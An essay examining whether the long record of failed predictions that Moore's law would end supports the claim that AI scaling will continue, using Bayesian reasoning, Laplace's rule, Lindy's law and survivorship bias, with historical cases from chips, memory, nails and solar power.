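# Do predicted technology walls always fall? Selection effects in the argument from Moore's law to AI scaling

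## The argument and the chip history behind it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, published the first version in 1965. Engineers, executives and journalists have been announcing its end since at least the 1990s, and chips kept improving past many of the dates they gave. People now cite that history in a dispute over how long artificial intelligence (AI) can keep improving as developers give it more computation and data. Sceptics think a limit is near, and a common reply is that experts once thought the same about chips and were wrong.

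Two terms make the reply easier to examine. A technology wall is a predicted point at which a measured trend of improvement stops or slows sharply. A failed warning is a prediction that a trend would end by some date, after which the trend continued. The argument then runs:

1. Well-informed people predicted again and again that Moore's law would hit a wall.
2. The dates passed and chips kept improving, so the warnings failed.
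3. The claim that AI is near a wall is a warning of the same kind.
4. If warnings of some kind have failed again and again, the next one will probably fail too.
5. Therefore the claim that AI is near a wall is probably wrong.

Premises 1 and 2 are historical claims that anyone can check, but much depends on what "improving" means, since a chip can gain transistors without becoming faster or cheaper. Premise 3 is an analogy between the chip industry and the AI industry. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* considers whether the law is evidence of an unstoppable march of technology or of one unusual period, in which the special properties of silicon combined with a steady run of engineering innovations. If the second reading is right, the chip record reflects conditions specific to silicon, which weakens premise 3. Premise 4 is ordinary induction, and its strength depends on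 how many warnings there were and how similar they were.

### Transistors, chips and nodes

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A small voltage on one part, the gate, controls whether current flows through the transistor. Current stands for a 1 and no current for a 0. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them.

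Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres, according to Cross's *Double, double, toil and trouble*, a survey The Economist published in March 2016. An Intel desktop chip of 2012 had 1.4 billion on 160 square millimetres, according to Scientific American's *Moore's Law*. Between the two, the count doubled every 2.1 years on average. Transistor density doubled only about every 2.6 years; the count grew faster because the chips also got bigger.

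Each generation of chip manufacturing, or process node, has a length as its name, such as 28 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). The length no longer measures any one feature. *Moore on Moore*, from The Chip Letter, reports that the industry's roadmap for the 5 nm node listed a spacing of 48 nm between neighbouring gates and 36 nm between neighbouring wires. This matters because several of the warnings name a node as the limit. Colvin (2024), in *The creator of Moore’s law said it couldn’t ‘continue forever’*, compared Intel's forthcoming "1.8 nm" chip with the width of a silicon atom, 0.21 nm. The chip's real features are much larger than the roughly nine atoms this comparison implies, so they have more room to shrink.

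### What Moore claimed

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components a chip should carry to minimize the cost of each one, rather than how many would fit. He ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor at the time, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. A piece of silicon and its package cost about the same however many components they hold, so adding components lowers the cost of each. But a more crowded chip is also more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it, and as makers throw away more chips, the cost of each working component rises again. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number, which was about 50 in 1965. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much, and 65,000 by 1975.

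Moore made this prediction by drawing a line through five data points for 1959 to 1964, which showed the number of components doubling each year. Ten doublings, a factor of 1,024, take a chip from about 64 components to about 65,000. Moore was less sure of the rate beyond the short term, but thought it would hold for at least ten years.

Ten years later, in his speech *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) analysed the sources of the growth so far. His annual doubling put the total rise in component count at about 65,000-fold since 1959. The width of the lines that makers could print on a chip had shrunk from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, which accounts for only a 25-fold gain in density. Some of the rest came from larger chips, and some from what he called cleverness, designers' success in squeezing out wasted space. He thought this last source was nearly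 exhausted, and he forecast that by about 1980 the count would double every two years instead of every year.

According to Mollick's (2006) history of the law, Moore had based his timing on a new type of memory chip that he expected to use almost all the available space. That product failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown came almost at once instead of five years later. The new rate was the one Moore had predicted, and it was much slower. A decade of annual doubling multiplies the count by about 1,000, while a decade of doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. The trend Moore described in 1965 therefore slowed sharply after little more than ten years, as he had warned it would, but hardly anybody remembers this as the end of Moore's law because the name passed to the new rate. Mollick concludes that the law is really "a number of different laws that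 have replaced each other in succession".

According to The Chip Letter, Moore attributed a third version, a doubling every 18 months, to his Intel colleague Dave House, who was estimating computer performance and allowed for transistors getting faster as well as more numerous. Whether a warning about "Moore's law" failed therefore depends on which version it was about, and the people who gave these warnings seldom specified one.

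### A sample of the warnings

Chip engineers joke that "the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years." Cross quoted the joke in a March 2016 survey, attributing it to Peter Lee, then a research executive at Microsoft. It was older than the survey, since McLellan (2016), in *The Economist on the End of Moore's Law*, that month called it a good joke that he "had forgotten". It appeared again under a new name in *Dawani's Law* (2022) on Seth's Blog. People usually tell the joke against the pessimists, but Cross followed it by reporting that the industry increasingly knew the end was coming.

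Taken literally, the joke also implies a better record for the pessimists than it seems to. If the number of people who have ever predicted the end of Moore's law really doubled every two years, then whenever the end came, half of them would have made their prediction within the previous two years and three quarters within the previous four. Most of the warnings would be well timed, and the long run of earlier failures would have come from a small minority of the people who gave one.

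Real warnings with dates on them are fewer than the joke suggests, but they exist.

- In 1997 the New York Times quoted the head of SanDisk, a maker of memory chips, forecasting a "brick wall" in 2014, which turned out to be the year in which Intel brought its first 14 nm chips to market.
- In 2009 Carl Anderson of IBM gave exponential growth only one or two more manufacturing generations, and chipmakers went on through 22 nm and 14 nm to reach 5 nm by 2020.
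- Also in 2009, Moore himself gave silicon "maybe five" more good years before the industry would have to move on to something else, as Silicon UK's *Prediction Accurate, 44 Years Later* reported, and in 2024 Intel was still preparing a denser generation of silicon chips.
- Colvin mentions experts, whom he does not name, who set the end at 2010 and the 28 nm node, and others who set it at 2020 and 5 nm, and the industry passed both.

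The first two come from a list in Scientific American, whose reporter was arguing that critics of Moore's law keep turning out to be wrong. Anderson also warned that the growth would last only for high-end chips, and the later history of costs seems to support that part of the warning better than the first.

Moore's own views changed more than his reputation suggests. In earlier decades he worried about how anyone would make features of 1 micron, and later of 0.25 microns. By 2012 Intel's process was at 22 nm, less than a tenth of 0.25 microns. In 2005 he saw no end in sight, but said he could see only a decade or so ahead. In 2007 he told an Intel conference that he expected the law to expire in ten to fifteen years, according to Fox News' *Moore's Law Won't Last Forever, Says Moore*. In 2009 he gave the "maybe five" estimate. He said in 2007 that for as long as he could remember, the fundamental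 limits had looked two or three generations away, and engineers had kept getting around them. The Chip Letter quotes Mark Bohr of Intel making the same point, that the end of Moore's law "is always 10 years away".

Moore's 2007 forecast, which put the end of his law between 2017 and 2022, is not on the list above because it is hard to call a failure. Government Technology's *Question of the Day for 090313* (2013) reported that Bob Colwell, a former chief architect at Intel, predicted in August 2013 that growth in chip complexity would hit a wall in about ten years and that Moore's law would no longer be true by 2022. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, declared the law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, called it "alive and well" that month. Gelsinger later conceded that transistor counts were doubling closer to every three years, according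 to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*. Colvin, who tells the chip story as a triumph of ingenuity, also grants that the two-year doubling has stopped. Moore and Colwell therefore did rather well on the rate of doubling, though "wall" was too strong a word because chips still gain transistors.

### From chips to AI, in three strengths

AI scaling means improving AI models by using more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to one or more of these inputs. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described the idea on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He compared the inputs to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops when one runs out, so a developer has to increase them together.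 He and his colleagues published scaling laws for language in early 2020, and found the same pattern for images, video and mathematics later that year.

Moore's law describes how the number of transistors on a chip grows over time, whereas an AI scaling law relates a model's error to its inputs, without reference to time. A scaling law could therefore hold perfectly while progress stalled for lack of money, chips or text. A warning about AI can concern either the scaling law itself or the supply of inputs, and the chip analogy may fit one better than the other.

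People draw conclusions of different strength from the chip record. The strongest is that walls always fall. Few writers say this outright, but G. Dan Hutcheson, a veteran chip industry analyst, came close. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law*, written around 2017, he likened belief in the wall to a conspiracy theory, said the wall "has never appeared", and gave his personal record on the subject as 38:0. Colvin claims that human ingenuity is infinite, though he promises solutions to only some of our problems. On AI, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scaling Laws* that the combined trend "will continue scaling just like Moore's Law", with new training methods taking over as older ones slow down.

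At least one wall held, which is enough to refute the bold version. Clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes per second, barely rose after the mid-2000s, as Cross noted. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the industry then turned to putting several processors on a chip, and computing kept advancing. They are making a different claim, that the wall was real but somebody will always find a way around, with progress judged by a broader measure than the one that stalled. Hutcheson has changed his mind. In October 2025, he declared Moore's law dead in its economic sense, because the cost of each unit of silicon area now rises faster than the density of transistors on it (Hutcheson 2025, *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*).

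The middle version, the one in the numbered argument, is that a new warning is probably wrong. Amodei holds something like it. He had heard a series of arguments that language models would never get past some point, and each time either more scaling or some workaround got past it, so he believed that "probably the scaling is going to continue". He acknowledged that his basis for this was "nothing but inductive inference". His evidence comes from AI rather than chips, so he doesn't need premise 3, but he has a much shorter history to draw on. A few walls that held would not refute this version, but it needs some estimate of how often such warnings fail and a reason to think the present one is typical.

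The most modest conclusion is that past false alarms justify some caution about a new one. A 2021 essay about Moore's law and AI on the discussion forum LessWrong takes this position. It treats the long, steady trend in transistor density as the default expectation, and the false alarms as a reason to be cautious about any new alarm that has no better grounds than the earlier ones. The essay also says that Moore's law will end, and that the end might come soon or suddenly. Someone could accept all of this and still think that AI is close to a wall, provided the evidence for that particular wall is good. It is easy to argue for the modest conclusion and then write as if one had established the bold one.

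All three versions rely on a record shaped by selection effects. A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the cases we see were filtered by a process related to what we want to know. One example is survivorship bias, which comes from judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Moore's law entered the debate about AI after about six decades of growth. If the doubling had stopped for good in 1975, few people outside the industry would know Moore's name, and nobody would joke about the people who had predicted that it would stop.

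## How much a run of failed warnings proves

Even if the list of failed warnings about Moore's law were complete and nobody had picked it to win an argument, it would, as a matter of probability, prove less about the next warning than people who cite it tend to assume.

The weakest version of the inference uses a single case. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. The blogger Scott Alexander criticized arguments of this kind in 2024. Everybody already knows that some past fears came to nothing, so one more example should hardly change anyone's mind. A past fear picked at random would be slightly better evidence, but people arguing a case choose examples that fit it. An opponent could as easily cite tobacco or leaded petrol, which people feared too little. The chip record is better evidence than coffee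 because it contains several failed warnings about one subject, and that subject is closer to AI.

### What a new warning adds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. Let W stand for "the trend will end within five years" and A for "experts are warning that it will". Then

P(W given A) = P(A given W) × P(W) / [P(A given W) × P(W) + P(A given not W) × P(not W)]

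P(W) is the prior, the probability of a wall before anyone hears the warning. Say it is 10%. If experts issue warnings 60% of the time whether or not a wall is near, the rule gives 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54), so the probability stays at 10%. If they issue warnings 90% of the time when a wall is near and 30% of the time otherwise, it gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. Three quarters of these experts' warnings would fail, yet each new warning would multiply the estimated probability of a wall by two and a half.

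A failed warning is a case of A without W. A long run of them raises the estimate of how often experts issue warnings when no wall is near. At worst, it shows that warnings are equally likely whether or not a wall is near, so a new warning leaves the probability of a wall at the prior of 10%. A new warning could lower the probability below 10% only if experts issued warnings less often before a wall than at other times, which people who cite Moore's law don't usually claim. If experts issued them 30% of the time before a wall and 60% of the time otherwise, a new warning would lower the probability to about 5%.

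Failed warnings discredit the people who gave them, but leave the wall about as likely as it was before they spoke. Alexander illustrates this in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with the example of Fidel Castro. If a pundit wrongly announced that Castro was about to die, the right estimate of Castro's chance of dying the following year was still the actuarial figure for a man of his age, and the pundit's mistake was no reason to lower it.

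The more confident a warning was, the more trust it should lose when it fails. Alexander compares two theories about the war in Ukraine. Under the first, each new type of weapon the West supplies carries a 2% chance that Russia uses a tactical nuclear weapon. Under the second, it carries no chance. Someone who starts out undecided between them should still give the first theory a 48.5% probability after three safe deliveries. If the chance under the first theory were 90% each time, that probability would fall to about 0.1%. Few people who predicted the end of Moore's law gave a probability. A "brick wall" in 2014 sounds confident, while Moore's "maybe five" more good years doesn't, so the two predictions shouldn't lose equal trust.

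The trend's survival is some evidence against a wall. Moore's law continued past 2014, which suggests that it was fairly robust, and this would be just as good a reason for confidence if the head of SanDisk had never made his forecast.

Premise 4 of the argument, that the next warning will probably fail too, may still be true. If the chance of a wall in any five-year period is 10%, an uninformed warning of a wall within five years will be wrong nine times out of ten, because trends rarely end in any particular five years. A warning based on good evidence would be more likely to be right.

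### Why false alarms pile up

Suppose someone announces every January for 40 years that a trend will end within five years, and it ends in December of the fortieth year. The last five warnings are right and the other 35 are wrong. Just before the end, the record looks even worse, because all 35 warnings that have come due have failed and the five correct ones are still pending.

Someone who announces every January that the trend will last at least another five years gets the opposite score, 35 right and five wrong. Each forecaster has repeated the same prediction for 40 years without showing any knowledge of the trend. The optimist's five mistakes all come at the end, when a correct forecast would have been most useful. The number of failures depends only on how long the trend lasts and how far ahead the forecaster looks, so we should expect many false alarms from any long trend that ends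 once, if people worry about it throughout.

Real forecasts have had this form. According to *FAB Expectations*, a 2008 article from the optics society SPIE, lithographers joke that the death of optical lithography, which uses light to print chip patterns, is always seven years away. People had started talking about its death at least 30 years earlier. Mark Bohr similarly remarked that the end of Moore's law is always ten years away.

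Alexander defends people who give such warnings with a story about a doctor. A patient wants to take an experimental drug, and the doctor advises against 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg, and by then the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud. Then 1,000 mg kills him. The doctor claimed only that the next dose might be dangerous, and Alexander doesn't count the earlier warnings as failed predictions.

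This defence covers only people who say that something might happen. A forecaster who is certain of a date and misses it was wrong. Alexander also restricts the defence to events that must happen eventually and become more likely over time, such as reaching a toxic dose of a drug. He contrasts these with one party abolishing democracy, which someone might predict before every election but which nothing makes inevitable. The end of Moore's law meets his conditions, because nobody can make a transistor smaller than an atom. The end of AI scaling probably does too, at least as a trend in inputs, since no company can keep multiplying its spending on computation for ever. Alexander was defending people who warn that AI will become dangerous, but his argument applies equally to people who keep predicting that AI will hit a wall.

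### Counting the failures

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession puts a number on a run of failures. If n warnings have been tested and all of them failed, the chance that the next one is right is

1 / (n + 2)

Suppose an unknown fraction p of warnings are right, and every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each failure makes small values of p more likely. After n failures, the average of p is 1 / (n + 2), which is the chance that the next warning is right. After ten failures, that chance is 1/12, or about 8%.

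The rule of succession assumes that the trials are independent and that every value of p is equally likely at the start (Zabell 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). The second assumption implies that the first warning had a 50% chance of being right, which is high for a prediction that a healthy trend will end within five years. A prior of similar shape that gave the first warning a 10% chance would give the next one a 5% chance after ten independent failures. The failures are evidence against a wall here because the trend survived the period covered by each warning.

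The rule gives very little support to the claim that walls always fall. Zabell derives a chance of (n + 1) / (N + 1) that all N trials go the same way when the first n have done so. After ten failed warnings, the chance that the next ten all fail is 11/21, or 52%. The chance that the next 90 all fail is 11%, and it approaches zero as the number of future warnings grows.

The most problematic assumption for the chip record is that the failed warnings are independent. Of the five in the previous section's sample, three (from the head of SanDisk, from Carl Anderson and from Moore in 2009) ran out at or near 2014, and the industry refuted all three largely by bringing out 14 nm chips and continuing from there. Five independent failures would leave a 14% chance that the next warning is right. If the list contains only three independent tests, in 2010, around 2014 and in 2020, the chance is 20%.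 Even three may be too many, since the same few companies passed each date using the same material.

Warnings can also fail together because they rest on the same mistake. Optical lithography is a well-documented case. The finest detail a machine can print is

k × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the optics and on the light-sensitive coating on the silicon. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, found that industry experts had been confidently predicting the end of the method since 1977. They took k to be about 1.0, thought lenses could not go beyond an aperture of about 0.167, and put the shortest practical wavelength at about 0.24 micrometres. This gave a limit of 1.44 micrometres. Lens makers then produced much larger lenses. Chipmakers learned to work with a smaller margin for focusing errors,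 which the experts had treated as fixed, and k came down to 0.8 in production. By 1994 experts put the limit at about 0.2 micrometres, and expected other methods to take over the most advanced chips within three or four years. The method's death was still a perennial topic in 2008.

Henderson describes the shared assumptions as unstated and largely unexamined. When the assumption about lenses proved wrong, all the forecasts that relied on it failed too, however many experts had made them. These experts expected X-rays or electron beams to replace light, so they were not predicting the end of Moore's law. But forecasters of Moore's law read the same journals and worked for the same firms, so their errors were probably related.

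Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, often a remarkably small number. In the simplest case, all the forecasts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have the same correlation. If that correlation is 0.5, the average of ten forecasts is about as precise as the average of 1.8 independent ones, and adding more forecasts of the same sort can never raise that figure above two. This calculation measures precision, while Laplace's rule counts trials, so the result carries over only roughly. Still, if ten failed warnings amount to two independent tests, the rule gives the next warning a 25% chance of being right, three times the chance it gives if all ten are counted as independent.

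### Lindy's law

Laplace's rule has another defect when the trials are periods of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. Treat the decade as one trial, and the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3. Treat it as ten trials of a year each, and the chance is 11/21, or 52%. The answer should not depend on the choice of unit. As the periods get shorter it settles at one half, and in general, for something that has lasted t years so far,

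P(end within s years) = s / (t + s)

The number of warnings does not appear in the formula, and only the age of the trend matters. The formula is a precise version of Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it already has. When s equals t, the chance that the trend ends is one half.

Alexander applied Lindy's law to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay of May 2026. The essay answers people who object to forecasts of AI progress on the grounds that all exponential curves eventually flatten into an S-shape, or sigmoid. He agrees that they do, but thinks the objection is empty without some idea of when. He recommends the law for cases of "true ignorance" and explains it with two geysers. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should not expect an eruption within the hour from one that last erupted 100,000 years ago,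 but an eruption within the hour is quite likely from one that last erupted ten minutes ago. He says most people date the era of AI scaling from 2019, which made the trend seven years old and the chance of its ending within another two years 2/9, or 22%.

For AI scaling over five years, the same formula gives 5/12, or 42%. For Moore's law, which is about 60 years old, it gives 5/65, or 8%. Someone who knew nothing else about either industry should therefore expect a five-year warning about chips to fail, but give one about AI close to even odds of being right. The chip record is reassuring about chips mainly because it is long, so it doesn't justify the same confidence about AI scaling, which is much younger.

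Alexander writes that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it has already, which could refer to the mean or the median remaining lifetime. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that such a law can hold for either one, but not both. The formula above is the median version, and its mean is infinite because the small chances of very long survival add up without limit. If the mean remaining lifetime equals the age instead, the chance of surviving another s years is (t / (t + s))², and the chance that the AI trend ends within two years rises from 22% to 40%.

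Ord shows that Lindy's law can hold even for things that don't get sturdier with age. A trend's hazard rate is the chance that it ends in the next period, given that it has lasted until now. If the rate is constant but unknown, each year of survival makes high values less likely, so the estimate falls even though the trend is as fragile as before. A version of the law holds even when the hazard rate is rising, as long as it rises no faster than some power of time. If it rises exponentially, as it does in human old age, the effect disappears. So someone can consistently believe that each step in chipmaking is harder than the last and expect a longer future for the trend the longer it survives.

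The law has done well in some tests. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula by assuming that we do not observe things at a special moment in their lives. He applied it to the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, according to Ord, 42 had closed, all of them within Gott's 95% ranges. The ranges were very wide, though, from 1/39 of a play's age to 39 times its age.

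Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objected that Gott's formula suits only things with no identifiable time scale. In 1999 he found six dogs over ten years old among his department's pets, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its current age. Gott's formula gave each dog an even chance of reaching that age, and Caves offered him two-to-one odds. Gott said that he didn't do bets, and Caves would have won all six. Gott's estimates for a large group of dogs of all ages would have been too high about as often as too low, but that doesn't help anyone predict how long one old dog will live.

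*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* makes a related criticism, with the example of the wheeled changing huts that bathers used from about 1735 to the early 1920s. Someone who predicted every year that the huts were halfway through their lifespan would have come within 25% of the true figure only about a quarter of the time, and would have been wrong in the final year. This criticism treats a probability distribution as a single forecast, so it doesn't apply to the version of the law that Alexander uses. But it is a fair criticism of anyone who says that a trend will last another 60 years because it has already lasted 60.

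The chance that Moore's law will last another 60 years is close to zero because of the size of atoms, yet Lindy's law puts it at one half. Doubling every two years for that long would mean 30 doublings, which would increase density about a billionfold. To achieve that by shrinking alone, chipmakers would have to reduce every length about 33,000 times. Neighbouring gates, which were 48 nm apart on the roadmap for the 5 nm node, would then be less than a hundredth of the width of a silicon atom apart. Even with gates one atom apart, chips would need about 20,000 layers of transistors to make up the difference.

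The result also depends on the choice of start date, mostly for young trends. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start for AI, which would lower the two-year figure from 22% to 18%. But he also says that the relevant age is the time since the trend last changed shape, and that researchers keep inventing new ways to get data when the old ones run short. If the latest such invention came two years ago and someone counts it as the start of a new trend, the figure rises to 50%.

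Alexander accepts that Lindy's law is a last resort. He writes that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it, as epidemiologists do when they know how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. Laplace attached a similar condition to his own rule. He calculated from 5,000 years of sunrises that the odds of another one tomorrow were 1,826,214 to one, but, as Zabell points out, he added that they were incomparably greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. Such understanding can also lower the odds that a trend will continue. By 1975 the number of components on a chip had doubled every year for 16 years, and Lindy's law would have put the chance of this trend ending within five years at 24%. Moore had studied the sources of the growth and knew that the trend was more likely to end than that.

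AI falls somewhere between the geyser and the epidemic. Forecasters know what data centres cost and how quickly companies can build them, but nobody fully understands why scaling laws work. Alexander demands that anyone who predicts a wall either produce a model of the process or accept Lindy's law as the default. That seems fair, but when a warning does come with a model, anyone who doubts it can't answer it by pointing to the age of the trend or to earlier warnings that failed.

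In 2004, clock speed had been rising for about 33 years, since Intel's first microprocessor. Lindy's law would have put the chance of a stall within two years at 2/35, or about 6%, but clock speed stalled at around that time because faster chips ran too hot. One miss like this does not refute the law, which implies that about one trend in 17 of that age will end within two years. Clock speed is also not a fair sample, because it was chosen as an example here for having stalled. A proper test would take every trend that had reached 33 years and count how many ended in the next two. The miss does count in favour of anyone who had looked at the cause. An engineer who had studied the heat problem in 2004 and put the chance of a stall at 50% would have given the outcome almost nine times the probability that Lindy's law did.

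## Survivorship in the choice of example

We used clock speed as an example above because it stalled, while people cite Moore's law in arguments about AI because it lasted. Both examples were chosen for their outcomes, so neither is evidence of how often such trends end.

Suppose 1,000 technologies are improving steadily, and each has a 20% chance of hitting a wall in each round of, say, five years. At the start of every round, somebody predicts that each surviving trend will end during that round. After ten rounds, about 107 trends are still going, since 1,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 107. Each has outlived all ten warnings, and its admirers could mock the pessimists as chip engineers do. Yet each still has a 20% chance of ending in the next round, because nothing in this model makes a trend safer as it gets older.

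The forecasters in the model are also right more often than the survivors' record suggests. Over the ten rounds they issue about 4,460 warnings, of which about 890, or one in five, are correct. All of the correct warnings concern trends that have ended, so someone who looks only at the surviving trends sees about 1,070 warnings, all of them wrong.

The same selection affects arguments from past fears of technology. In the Munk Debate on AI risk, LeCun mentioned that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people thought nobody could breathe on a train going 50 km/h. The investor Marc Andreessen has made a similar argument about fire. These technologies are available as examples because they turned out to be safe enough to keep. Anyone who warned that airships were too dangerous for mass transport was right, so airships don't appear on such lists.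 We could add AI to the list only if we already knew it was safe, which is the point in dispute.

This objection doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Someone could answer it by showing that most of the technologies people feared turned out to be harmless, but that would require counting all of them, including the ones that did cause harm. The count would also be hard to interpret, since some technologies are safe partly because governments listened to the warnings and regulated them.

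### When survival is good evidence

Defenders of the chip argument have a good reply to the first model, which is that trends differ in sturdiness. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 trends have a 5% chance of ending in each round and the other 500 have a 30% chance. At the start, the average risk is 17.5%. After ten rounds about 299 of the sturdy trends survive (500 × 0.95¹⁰) and only about 14 of the fragile ones (500 × 0.7¹⁰). A survivor picked at random is therefore sturdy with a probability of about 95%, and its risk in the next round is

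(299 × 5% + 14 × 30%) / 313 ≈ 6%

Here survival has cut the estimated risk by almost two thirds. The estimate fell because the fragile trends dropped out, not because any trend became safer. Laplace's rule, which gave a 1/12 chance of a wall after ten failed warnings, assumes that trends vary even more than they do here. In the first model, where all trends are alike, ten failed warnings don't lower the risk.

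A surviving trend has the same record in both models, ten rounds and ten failed warnings, so studying Moore's law more closely won't show which model is right. We also need to know what happened to the trends that ended. If somebody had listed all 1,000 trends at the start and followed them, the share of remaining trends that ended in each round would stay at 20% in the first model, but in the second it would fall from 17.5% in the first round to about 11% in the fifth and 6% in the eleventh. The list has to be made before the outcomes are known, because one compiled later from memory will underrepresent trends that ended early.

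A trend's survival shows that its risk was probably low in the past, but this is a guide to the future only if the risk stays about the same. Suppose the sturdy trends in the second model all depend on some resource that runs out after the tenth round, which raises their risk from 5% to 30%. Their records up to that point would look the same, but the next warning would be five or six times as likely to be right as those records imply. Ruling this out requires knowing what keeps the trend going and how much of it is left, which is the kind of knowledge Moore had about chips in 1975.

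### Trends that stalled

Moore's law is one of several computing trends that have names of their own. In October 2026 MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026) introduced an article by Volkan Gurses, *How far can we push computing?*, with the statement that the easy descent to ever smaller transistors "has now stalled". The article covers five trends, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026):

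- Moore's law has slowed.
- Dennard scaling, under which smaller transistors ran faster without using more power per unit of chip area, has ended.
- Koomey's law, which concerns how much computation a machine performs per joule of energy, has begun to flag.
- Kryder's law, which concerns how densely a magnetic disk stores data, has slowed to a crawl.
- Keck's law, which concerns the capacity of optical fibre, is flattening.

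Koomey, the researcher behind the third of these, also presented data through 2025 that show Moore's law slowing (*What's next for computing?*, 2026).

An article about a slowdown will tend to include trends that slowed, so five out of five is not a base rate. But selection also works in the other direction, because people rarely name a law after a trend that lasts only three years. These five had therefore all proved durable before they weakened.

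These trends also weakened while they were still far from physical limits. Energy use is closest to its limit, according to *Media Monitor*, but today's chips still use up to a million times the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit of information. Optimists often point out, correctly, that physics leaves a lot of room for improvement, but that room didn't keep the trends on course, because they depended on what engineers could build at a price customers would pay.

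Hard disks show that a trend's past speed reveals little about how long it will last. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) collects cost histories for dozens of technologies. It reports that the price of hard disk storage fell by about 44% a year over 20 years, compared with 39% a year for transistors over 38 years. Someone choosing computing's most impressive trend by these rates would have picked disks, but nobody now cites Kryder's law, the disk counterpart of Moore's law, to show that walls always fall.

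DRAM, the main working memory of a computer, had a similar history. Its price fell by about 36% a year over the 37 years in Farmer and Lafond's data, a rate that would cut it about 90-fold in a decade. Since about 2010, the density of DRAM has only about doubled per decade. Density and price are different measures, but makers have lost most of the gain that used to come from shrinking the cells. Each cell stores a bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, and it is hard to make a smaller capacitor hold enough charge. Makers now plan to build the cells in layers, which could start a faster trend. Whether the slowdown counts as a wall or as a pause before the next method may depend on how many years a reader is prepared to wait.

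The airspeed record is an example from outside computing. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the record rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets. Each generation improved until it reached its limit, and then a better one replaced it. People mean this kind of progress when they say that somebody will always find a way around a wall. But the record stopped rising in 1976, when the American SR-71 spy plane reached about 3,500 km/h, and it has stood for 50 years. Alexander thinks this happened because the last technology reached its limit and nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop the next one. He thinks a smart engineer could have predicted the technical limit and a smart economist the lack of incentive. He may be right, but he doesn't mention anyone who did, and stalls are easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

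Nails are a much older case. The economist Sichel found in *The Price of Nails since 1695* that their price fell by a factor of about ten, relative to overall consumer prices, between the late 1700s and the middle of the 20th century. That is only about 1.5% a year, but the decline lasted more than twice as long as Moore's law has so far, and manufacturers changed their methods dramatically during it. Nails made up 0.4% of American GDP in 1810, according to NBER's *Tracking the Price of Nails since 1695*, a share comparable to that of household spending on personal computers today.

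Around 1950 the price of nails began to rise, partly because materials became more expensive. Part of the rise may also come from the statistics, since American producers shifted to specialty nails when imports took over the basic ones. The cost of an installed nail, including labour, rose much less because nail guns save labour. This broader measure makes the stall look milder, as a broader measure does for chips, but it doesn't restore the earlier decline. Under Lindy's law, that decline would have had an even chance in 1950 of lasting until about 2100.

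The price of bricks stalled even earlier. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, reports that bricks haven't become cheaper since the mid-19th century, despite massive improvements in how people make them (Marginal Revolution, *Brian Potter on what he has learned writing Construction Physics*, 2025). Individual construction tasks have on average not become cheaper since at least the 1950s. Bricks are a warning against judging a trend by the amount of invention around it.

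### Trends that outran the forecasts

One could just as easily list examples for the other side. Alexander awards mock prizes to forecasters who kept predicting a slowdown that didn't come, and two of his winners have nothing to do with chips or AI.

One example is the United Nations, which repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling at about the same pace. In South Korea, the rate fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, well below what most demographers had thought likely. It rose slightly in 2024, and Alexander thinks the decline there may now be over, while in Colombia and Chile it continues. A birth rate can't go below zero, so the UN was certain to be right eventually. Its mistake was to expect the decline to start flattening at the time of each projection.

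The other is the International Energy Agency, which repeatedly forecast in its annual World Energy Outlook that growth in new solar power would level off, but the growth continued year after year. According to Farmer and Lafond, the price of a solar module fell 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, from about $1,910 per watt in 2013 dollars ($256 at the time) to $0.82. Despite that fall, an optimistic scenario from the agency had solar panels supplying only 16% of the world's electricity in 2050.

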